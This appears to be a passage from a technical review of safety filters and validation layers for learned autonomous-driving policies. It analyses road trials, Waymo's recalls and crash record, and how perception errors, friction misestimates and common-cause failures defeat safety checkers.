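Here ε_view is the error in the camera-based view, ε_path is the error in following the chosen path, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and δ_view measures how much the views in the second stage of training differ from those on the road.

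Their training used a discount factor γ of 0.98, so the last term equals 5,000 × R_max × δ_view. Any return lies between −50R_max and 50R_max, so two returns can differ by at most 100R_max. Once δ_view reaches 0.02, the last term is at least 100R_max, and the formula no longer rules out even the largest possible loss.

With a δ_view of 0.02, the best possible classifier, shown one view at a time, could correctly label views as simulated or real only 51% of the time. Huang and colleagues report no measurement of δ_view, but a difference that small is implausible between a simulated town and a real street in winter. The formula also limits only the average reward lost, so a policy can stay within the limit and still cause a rare crash.

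### Sixty trials in Madison

On 23 December 2025, the team tested the policy in a full-size electric Ford van on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. A safety driver was on board, and the software limited the van to 15 km/h. The van followed a route the team had recorded by driving it once.

They ran a second policy through the same pipeline for comparison. During training, both policies received part of their reward from a model that compared camera images with short descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. The main policy's reward also came from a larger model that looked for hazards across several images. Neither model controlled the van during the tests. Each policy had 20 trials in each of three scenarios:

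| Scenario | Main policy succeeded | Comparison policy succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Responding to a stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of the main policy's trials and 16 of the comparison policy's. The main policy failed one more trial and the comparison policy failed two more because the van stayed safe but didn't finish in time.

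With only 20 trials, the 95% interval for 18 successes runs from about 70% to 97%, so the difference between 18 and 14 successes could be chance. The difference in interventions at the stop sign is too large to be explained by chance, with intervals of 8% to 42% and 58% to 92%. These intervals apply only to repeats of the same scene under the same conditions, not to rain, darkness or another street.

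### Why the road results look better

The main policy succeeded in 75% to 90% of trials on the road but on only 27% of routes in simulation, because the road tests were much easier. The simulated town contained 20 other vehicles, 20 pedestrians, 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles, which often cut in front of the car. Each road trial involved a single manoeuvre on a straight or gently curving street. None of the three road scenarios included a traffic light, while red lights accounted for 13 of the 22 failures in simulation.

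The low speed also made the camera's limited range less important. The bird's-eye view covered up to about 20 m ahead. If a van takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 4 m to stop from 15 km/h and 31 m from 50 km/h. At the higher speed, it could not stop before reaching an obstacle that first appeared at the edge of the view.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept the road scenarios simple. They interpret the results as evidence that the policy can cope with a real camera and a real van, but not that it can handle new roads or dense traffic, which commercial fleets face every day. To measure the gap between simulation and the road, they would have needed to run the same three scenarios in the simulator, and they report no such test.

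### What could stop the van

The van's safety layer limited its speed and how quickly it could change its steering. It also applied the brakes fully and straightened the wheels if any of the following happened:

- the policy produced an invalid number
- the camera stopped sending images, or the software lost its connection to the vehicle
- somebody pressed the emergency stop button
- the van left a permitted area
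- the van drifted more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane
- an obstacle came within a set distance

If the safety driver turned the wheel with enough force, the software gave up control.

Most of these triggers detect faulty equipment or a human command. Only the lane and obstacle triggers respond to ordinary driving errors, and they appear in the published pseudocode but not among the braking triggers listed in the main description. The lane trigger takes its measurements from the same camera-based view as the policy, so an error in that view could affect both. Unlike a shield, neither trigger computes in advance which states are safe.

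This layer could not make a poor policy safe. It protected both policies, yet the safety driver still had to intervene in 16 of the comparison policy's 20 trials at the stop sign. Because the protection was the same, the drop from 16 interventions to 4 came from the better policy, and the safety driver still had to handle those four.

The layer's contribution is harder to judge when the main policy succeeded. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the emergency brake was triggered. When they replayed recorded images from the stop-sign scenario through the policy, its chosen speed averaged 32.4 km/h with a clear road and 30.0 km/h with a hazard detected by the software. With a limit of 15 km/h, the van would have driven at the same speed in both cases.

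The van did stop during successful trials, and replaying single images only roughly predicts how a policy behaves when its actions affect the images it receives next. In the trial the team describes in detail, the van slowed early and smoothly, which looks more like the policy braking than an emergency stop. A log of every intervention would be enough to tell whether the policy stopped the van.

### Training under a supervisor

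Another approach is to train on the vehicle from the start. The H-DSAC team did this on a campus, with a human driver as the safety layer. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) instead used software as the safety layer, on a one-tenth-scale racing car.

Before training, they calculated a safe set by working backwards from the walls of the track. They divided the map into squares 2.5 cm wide and considered 41 headings and nine steering angles. While the car drove, a supervisor checked ten times a second where the policy's steering would take it. If the next state was outside the safe set, a conventional controller steered the car back towards the centre of the track. The policy received a penalty of 1 for each intervention and no other reward.

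The policy started with random weights and no practice in simulation. It drove two laps at 2 m/s, which took about 800 steps. Training lasted ten minutes, including pauses while the computer updated the policy. By the end the supervisor rarely had to intervene. Evans and colleagues then switched the supervisor off, and the policy drove alone on this track and on a second one.

They compared it with a policy trained for 30,000 steps in simulation without a supervisor. The table gives results for the first track. Total curvature measures how much the car weaves, so a lower figure means smoother driving.

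| Measure | Trained in simulation | Trained with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time on the real track | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Total curvature on the real track | 207.5 | 86.3 |
| Total curvature in simulation | 274.6 | 34.2 |

The policy trained with the supervisor drove better on the real car, but this doesn't show that training on the car closed the gap between simulation and reality. The supervised method was already much smoother in simulation, where that gap doesn't exist. The two policies also had different rewards, since only the one trained without the supervisor earned points for progress along the track. Training on the real car may have helped, but a fair test would use the same reward and supervisor for both policies.

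The experiment is more informative about the supervisor. At first, the policy rarely chose a safe action, so the supervisor often had to correct it, and the car never crashed. Unlike in the van trials, we can credit software with keeping an untrained policy safe on a real vehicle.

The task was far simpler than driving on a road, however, because the walls didn't move, the software had a complete map, and the speed was constant. The safe set guarantees only that at least one of the nine steering angles is safe, and Evans and colleagues don't describe any check that the fallback controller picks a safe one. Steering towards the centre is usually right on an empty track, but on a road there may be another car in the way.

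In a separate simulated test, Evans and colleagues trained policies with a supervisor on four tracks and then removed it. On one track, these policies completed 95% of laps without a crash, compared with 70% for conventionally trained policies. That is a clear improvement, but policies that crash on 5% of laps still need a supervisor.

### A hundred cars in Nashville

In November 2022, researchers tested RL speed controllers in 100 Nissan Rogues during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the controllers, which were meant to save fuel by smoothing stop-and-go traffic. Human drivers steered and supervised the cars throughout.

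The policy could control the car's speed only by adjusting two settings on its factory-fitted cruise control, the maximum speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The gap could be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The software first limited the policy's chosen speed to between 24 km/h below and 8 km/h above the car's average speed over the past second. It then limited the result to between 32 and 117 km/h, so the setting was at least 32 km/h even when the car was stationary. The cruise control then set the acceleration using its own measurement of the distance ahead, which the policy never received.

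This arrangement greatly limits the harm that a bad policy can do. If the policy chooses too high a speed in a queue, the cruise control still keeps its distance from the car in front. The protection depends on the cruise control, though, and its gap settings don't guarantee that the car can always stop in time. At 20 m/s, the settings give gaps of 24, 30 and 40 m. If the car ahead is moving at the same speed and can brake at 8 m/s², the RSS formula with the earlier response time requires a gap of 43 m if the following car brakes at 4 m/s² and 18 m if it brakes at 7 m/s².

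The same team had also developed a controller that set the acceleration directly, which the 100 cars did not use. In simulation, a failsafe made the car brake at 3 m/s² whenever the gap fell below

h_min = 6 × [v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead]

where v is the car's speed and v_lead is the speed of the car ahead. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, the threshold is 30 m. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m, which leaves the car behind 86 m. Braking at 3 m/s², that car needs 150 m, so this rule alone cannot prevent a collision. Jang and colleagues used the failsafe to improve training and expected the car's other safety systems to protect it on the road. Simulated results with this failsafe are therefore not evidence about the systems that protected the 100 cars.

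The road test also revealed faults in the software that connected the policy to the car and to a central server. The server sent each car a recommended speed based on traffic further ahead. On the first day, when only five cars were running the RL controller, the speed setting sometimes jumped to 95 km/h while a car was at a standstill. The controller was supposed to operate only in westbound cars, but on the third day some eastbound cars were identified as westbound. The server was also offline for about ten minutes that day, and on the fourth day it responded slowly or not at all. By the fifth day the team had fixed the server problem, and all 100 cars used the controller. A simulator that contains only the policy and a model of traffic would not reveal such faults.

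Jang and colleagues estimated from camera recordings that vehicles close behind the test cars varied their speed less and used less fuel. They could not measure how much of this was due to the controllers, because nobody knows what the traffic would have done without them. These results describe traffic flow, and judging safety would also require counts of how often drivers took over or the cars braked hard, which the team did not publish.

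The Nashville test exposed the policy to far more real drivers than the van trials did. It shows that a policy with very limited control can operate in ordinary traffic, with a cruise control and an attentive human as safeguards. But without a record of interventions, we can't tell how much the policy depended on each.

### A fighter aircraft with a pilot on board

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has tested learned policies in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the aircraft flew a practice dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

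Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. This suggests that policies trained in simulation can control a fast, complex aircraft after extensive testing and revision. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the dogfights did not test it.

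## What safety layers do commercial fleets run, and what does their record show?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million km) with nobody at the wheel. Unlike the vehicles in the Madison and Nashville tests, its driverless taxis have no safety driver to correct the policy.

### Waymo's validation layer

When Waymo trains its driving software in simulation, a second model called the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo says the Critic also reviews recordings from the road. When it flags poor driving, the software generates better alternatives for that scene and adds them to the training data. Engineers then test the new version in simulation, and it goes into the cars only after a safety review. Ren and colleagues similarly used takeovers to identify mistakes, but a driverless car has no driver to take over, so Waymo uses the Critic to find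 them.

The models that Waymo trains this way are too large to run in a car, so smaller models are trained to reproduce their behaviour and drive the car instead. Tests of a large model therefore don't establish how its smaller copy will behave.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a separate onboard layer checks each of the learned driver's proposed trajectories against hard physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer "acts as a hard backstop".

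This is a post-shield for whole trajectories, but unlike the shields in the research literature, it is partly learned. Waymo mentions RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. A learned checker may recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but the proofs for shields don't apply to it because they require an explicit model and an exact calculation of what is safe.

Waymo's two descriptions leave out what the car does after the safety layer rejects a trajectory. It could take the next-best trajectory, hand over to a fallback controller or simply brake, and these responses would have very different effects in traffic. The descriptions also omit which traffic laws the layer checks and how many times it intervenes. The model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the model and the safety layer may share some errors.

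### NVIDIA, Aurora and Torc

NVIDIA's design is closer to the Simplex architecture. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described it at the CES trade show in January 2026, using the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the example. The car runs a learned driving system and a conventional one side by side. An evaluator lets the learned system drive when its confidence that the system can handle the situation is high enough, and otherwise switches to the simpler, conventional one. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver supervises both programs.

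Aurora, which develops automated lorries, uses learned models to propose and rank manoeuvres, and every manoeuvre must satisfy rules that the company calls invariants. This works like masking, since the lorry chooses among the proposals that satisfy the rules. The system also needs at least one acceptable proposal at every moment, the property that Kim and colleagues checked in advance for their robot. Torc, a lorry company owned by Daimler Truck, and PlusAI also surround their learned models with rule-based guardrails.

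None of the four companies is known to have published how often its checks override the learned driver. Without that number, outsiders can assess the vehicle's overall performance but not how much the safety layer contributes to it.

### Waymo's crash record

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers shows 95% fewer serious crashes, a twentyfold reduction, and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury. When the fleet had driven well over 100 million miles, Waymo claimed a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

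Waymo's own safety researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. They divide the number of crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. They estimate the rate for human drivers in the same areas from police crash records and mileage data.

Outsiders can check the count of Waymo's crashes because the law requires the company to report them. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish, because people often don't report minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The result also depends on which roads they include. Few serious crashes go unreported, but they are rare, so those figures are based on fewer events. Even so, a benchmark would have to overstate the human rate by a factor of 20 to erase a 95% reduction, and by a factor of more than five to erase an 82% reduction.

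The comparison is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do on the roads where they operate. It measures the combined effect of the sensors, the policy, the validation layer, remote assistance and the choice of where to drive. It leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, which is what most of the regulators' complaints are about.

### Six recalls

Waymo owns its driverless cars, so in a recall it usually updates their software or restricts where they drive. Waymo writes the recall reports and NHTSA publishes them.

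| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software, from November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on past a stopped school bus | Software, completed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Limits on operation, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed | Software and operational changes |
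| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter and stay in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandle an officer's directions at a junction | Software, completed in November 2026 |

The first of these, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), is the clearest failure of collision avoidance, because the barriers were solid objects in the car's path. The flood recall is less clear-cut. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross and still only slow down, which was too weak a response. NHTSA records that, as an interim measure, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April 2026.

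### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, traffic in both directions usually has to stop because children may be crossing. In 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta broke this rule when it stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car turned right to avoid the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it and drove down its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, but didn't hit anything.

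Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

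The car had recognised the school bus and had stopped, or begun to stop, for it. The software then wrongly ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus, and the fix reverses that order. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, but it became dangerous only when engineers changed a different part of the system.

A checker that enforced the school-bus law as a hard rule would have blocked these manoeuvres regardless of what the driving software calculated. Waymo says its layer checks traffic laws, yet the cars drove on. The layer may not have had this rule at the time, or it may have relied on the same mistaken judgement that the bus was about to move. The recall report doesn't mention the layer.

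The first known school bus violation was on 22 September 2025. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall report lists 12 police citations and no collisions. The Austin school district alone documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

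Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is now examining further incidents with Austin school buses, including one on 12 January 2026 and another on 14 January, about two months after the software update.

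On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the behaviour, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the cars have driven for much longer since, and the fleet has grown.

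The rate of incidents per school bus encountered would show whether Waymo's software fix worked, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holiday, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

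### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles, describes 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

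Waymo gave two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave so much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway that it could steer the car into the closed lane.

A closed lane is a hard case for the filters described earlier because it often contains nothing to hit. A filter that checks only for other vehicles and road edges might rate it as the safest place to drive. The danger comes from people and machines that the car can't yet detect. If a car enters at 30 m/s and a worker steps out 40 m ahead, then with a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 79 m to stop and would hit the worker at about 23 m/s. At 15 m/s, it would stop within 24 m.

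The June remedy makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The remedy also improves recognition of these zones and ranks them above other freeway hazards. Waymo added information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Cones marked the closed lanes in the last three incidents too. Three days before those incidents, Waymo had updated its software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

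Also on 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, with patrol cars weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department considered them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV cited the traffic break and a 5 November incident in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* notes that both happened after the restrictions and corrections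 that followed the May incidents.

The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work and that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though it still tests there with trained staff at the wheel. On 19 November it filed the second freeway recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events and says Waymo is still working on the remedy.

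Several of these errors came in groups. Seven cars entered the Bay Area roadworks on one day, and five entered the Phoenix zones on another. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place and will keep making it until somebody intervenes. Shared software also lets the company correct every car at once, if the correction works.

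### An officer out of sight

The other recall of 19 November concerned junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

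A human driver told to wait by an officer knows that the order still applies when a lorry blocks the officer from view. Software has to store the order as part of its state. If the state contains only what the sensors detect at that moment, the order is lost once the officer is hidden, and a green traffic light may be the only signal left. Likewise, a shield could enforce "stay until the officer waves you on" only if its model of the world records that somebody told the car to stop.

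Waymo interprets situations such as an officer's hand signals with a vision-language model, which applies knowledge learned from text to images. The company says such models are too slow for real-time control, so this one sends hints to a faster system that drives the car. Waymo has not said whether the fault lay in reading the gesture, passing on the hint or retaining it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says this social side of driving is the hard part for robotaxis. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding collisions that the traffic-break incident would probably have turned out all right, but agrees with the decision to stop freeway driving. The crash statistics and most of the recalls fit that assessment. Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding visible objects than at obeying the temporary rules that people create with cones, stop arms and gestures.

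The two skills overlap, though, since misreading the officer led to a collision. How a car judges a scene also affects how much room it has to avoid a collision. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NHTSA says the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

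A car can do little to avoid a child who runs out too close in front of it, but it can control how fast it approaches. Double-parked cars outside a school at that hour are a reason to slow down before anyone appears. RSS has rules for places with poor visibility, but their result depends on how fast the designer assumes a hidden pedestrian might move. NHTSA has opened an investigation into the collision.

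### Driving without a separate checker

Some companies want one neural network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such end-to-end systems.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued for this approach in October 2025. He said engineers can't write down everything that good driving requires. For example, it may be sensible to go round a large puddle by using the oncoming lane when the road is clear, and a network can learn that judgement from human driving. He also argued that dividing the system into perception, prediction and planning loses information at each boundary. When a single network does everything, training can adjust all of it to improve the final action.

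These general arguments against hand-built parts also apply to a rule-based checker. A rule against crossing into the oncoming lane would stop the car at the puddle, and each exception engineers add makes the checker more complicated and harder to verify. Waymo's school-bus recall lends the argument some support, because a change to the prediction software disrupted a hand-designed feature that depended on it.

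Waymo objects that it is hard to tell why a pure end-to-end system made a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo a mistake by reloading. Thirumalai also said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

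Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends, because they favour a company with years of tests and driving data. The recalls also weaken Waymo's argument somewhat, because its cars drove past school buses and into closed lanes even though the company considers a validation layer essential. But an end-to-end system without a checker would have to learn the same rules from examples, and situations such as a police traffic break are rare in any company's data.

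A company could also combine the two approaches, because a shield can supervise any policy, including an end-to-end network. But the shield needs to know where the other road users are, and a network that turns images directly into steering commands doesn't provide that information. Waymo's model produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout, partly so that the car can validate its plans against them. For a network without such outputs, engineers would have to build a second perception system for the shield, and that system would also have to recognise the cones, the stop arm and the officer.

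## How can a safety layer fail or be attacked?

A second perception system for the shield would help only if it didn't fail at the same moments as the first. Even when the shield sees the obstacle, its safety guarantee holds only if the tyres grip as the model predicts, other road users stay within the assumed limits, each check finishes in time, and the rules cover the situation.

### When perception is wrong

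Traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its picture of the scene without checking it, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). That picture can be wrong even if every component works, because fog or glare can impair a working sensor. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) trace the faults of cameras, lidar and radar to hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. They note that software that merges data from several sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. A car may therefore keep driving with less redundancy than its designers intended.

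A shield can account for perception errors by considering several possible states. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, made the perception software output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the software can't tell a plastic bag from a child, the car has to treat the object as a child. The chosen probability holds only if new images resemble the ones used for calibration. The possible states may also require incompatible actions, leaving the shield with none it can permit.

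In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead measured how often perception makes each kind of error and put a confidence interval around each rate. Suppose the shield starts with a probability of 40% to 60% that the road is clear. Perception then reports a clear road, which it does 70% to 90% of the time when the road is clear and 20% to 40% of the time when it isn't. The updated probability lies between 54% and 87%, and the shield relies on the lower figure.

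As with the earlier limits on risk per decision, small risks add up. A 99% safety guarantee per step falls to 37% over 100 steps, although the actual probability of staying safe may be much higher. The strictest version of the shield was practical on two of four small test problems but required too much computation on the other two, which had 82 and 344 states. The intervals for the error rates account for the uncertainty from a limited sample, but a first snowfall could push the actual rates outside them.

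### When the road is slippery

The friction coefficient is the ratio of the greatest force a tyre can exert on the road to the load it carries. At 20 m/s, a car needs at least 22 m to stop if the coefficient is 0.92, 28 m if it is 0.72, and 82 m on ice, where it is 0.25. A shield that assumes too much grip fails as the earlier dry-road shield did on ice.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured in simulation the effect of giving a safety filter the wrong friction value. Their controller drove so aggressively that, without a filter, the car left the track in every trial. The filter used a learned approximation of reachability analysis and took the assumed friction as one of its inputs. The true friction was 0.92.

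| Error in the assumed friction | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.10 either way | 0% |
| 0.20 too low | 40% |
| 0.20 too high | 43% |
| 0.30 either way | About 90% |

Assuming too little grip also failed, because the filter's overcautious commands could take the car off the track. On a more slippery surface, overestimating grip was worse than underestimating it. With a true friction of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73% of trials, compared with 17% when assuming 0.52. Checking the worst case within 10% of the assumed friction made the car only about 3% slower on unfamiliar tracks.

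The team also tested the filter on a full-size car while a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor. The car stayed inside in every session, with assumed friction values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface whose actual friction was 0.92. All the tests were on dry tarmac, and none included an error as large as 0.20, where the filter began to fail in simulation.

Software can estimate friction as the car drives. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) adds a monitor that lowers the estimated grip when the measurements don't fit the model. In simulations with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.05, the car needed 24.4% less time than with a conservative controller.

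But an estimate based on how the tyres respond can't reveal ice before the car reaches it. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a car travelling at about 10 m/s towards a patch of black ice with one or two obstacles on or near it. The car detected the ice only on reaching it. Filters whose only fallback was hard braking failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials, while a filter that could choose between braking, moving left, moving right and carrying on failed in none.

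The filter's success also depended on how it chose among its four fallbacks. It picked the one that left the widest range of permitted controls. A variant with the same fallbacks that always made the smallest change to the planned action failed in 34% of trials. As in the earlier tests of projection, the smallest correction can leave too narrow a range of controls for the next one.

### Other drivers, deadlines and missing rules

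RSS assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than a set limit, but a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, RSS with the earlier settings requires a gap of 43 m, which assumes that the front car travels another 25 m before it stops. If the front car stops instantly and the following car brakes no sooner or harder than RSS requires, they collide at about 14 m/s. A longer gap would help, as would watching the traffic beyond the car ahead. Reachability software can also drop an assumption once another road user violates it, but by then the car may have no safe action left.

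A safety filter can fail by taking too long to check a command. In the black-ice test, another filter with the same four fallbacks also avoided every failure, but it took 494 milliseconds per check on average, while the driving software updated its commands every 50 milliseconds. The filter from Kim, Okamoto and colleagues averaged 5.9 milliseconds, but a crowded scene could take longer. A car therefore needs a timer that starts an already checked fallback plan when a check overruns.

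Rules can be incomplete as well as wrong. The filter from Sahin and colleagues keeps the car's centre of gravity between the edges of the track. A car 1.8 m wide could satisfy this rule with its outer wheels 90 cm over the edge. The rule also doesn't cover rollovers.

Monitors can look for situations the designers didn't plan for. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes monitors for known difficult conditions such as bad weather, for unusual activity inside the neural network, and for outputs that break set limits. *EvoEye* (2026) instead trains a monitor that uses signals from across the driving software to predict whether the car will collide within the next few seconds, and refines it with simulated scenarios. Like other learned checkers, this monitor has not been proven correct, and its training covers only the kinds of failure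 the simulator can produce.

### When the driver and the checker fail together

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error in one case in 10,000, and the checker misses one error in 100. If the failures are independent, one dangerous error gets through per million cases. Now suppose that a tenth of the policy's errors have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a pedestrian whom the shared cameras can't see. The rate at which errors get through is

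p × [c + (1 − c)m]

where p is the policy's error rate, c is the share of errors with a common cause, and m is the checker's miss rate for the rest. With c at 0.1, the result is 10.9 per million, or about eleven times as many.

| Errors with a common cause | Get through per million cases, checker misses 1 in 100 | Get through per million cases, checker misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
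| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

Once a tenth of the errors come from a cause that also makes the checker fail, making the checker ten times better at catching the rest hardly helps. Engineers gain far more by removing the shared cause.

Using different sensors for the driving system and its safety checker reduces the overlap in what they miss but does not eliminate it. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded scenes. Within 10 m of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. Both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their failures were independent. A lidar checker would therefore have missed 28% of the objects that a camera-based driver overlooked, rather than the 16% expected under independence.

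These miss rates are much higher than a working car's would be, because the detectors were research models, some of the labelled objects were partly hidden, and a moving car gets many chances to see each object. The overlap in misses matters more than the rates, and a hidden object is a good example of a common cause of misses.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that safety violations become much more frequent when strong light overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar at the same time. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar can also fail together, because their software sometimes struggles to separate a stationary object from the background.

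Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, shows the problem on public roads. Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, including a fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the software might have affected three of them. NHTSA also found further crashes in which the software failed to detect the poor visibility or warned too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The human driver is the last check on FSD, but low sun can dazzle the driver too. The regulator upgraded its investigation in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over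 visibility issues*.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives a more reassuring result. In its accident model, perception and the policy failed together much less often than the policy failed while perception worked. This result depends on the model's assumption that perception seldom fails. Adding a checker would also make perception errors a larger proportion of the remaining failures, because a checker can catch a bad decision based on a correct view of the scene but not one based on an error that it shares.

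Learned components can share errors even when they use different sensors. A policy and a checker trained on the same recordings may both fail on an object that rarely appears in those recordings. This concern applies to any learned checker, including Waymo's validation layer.

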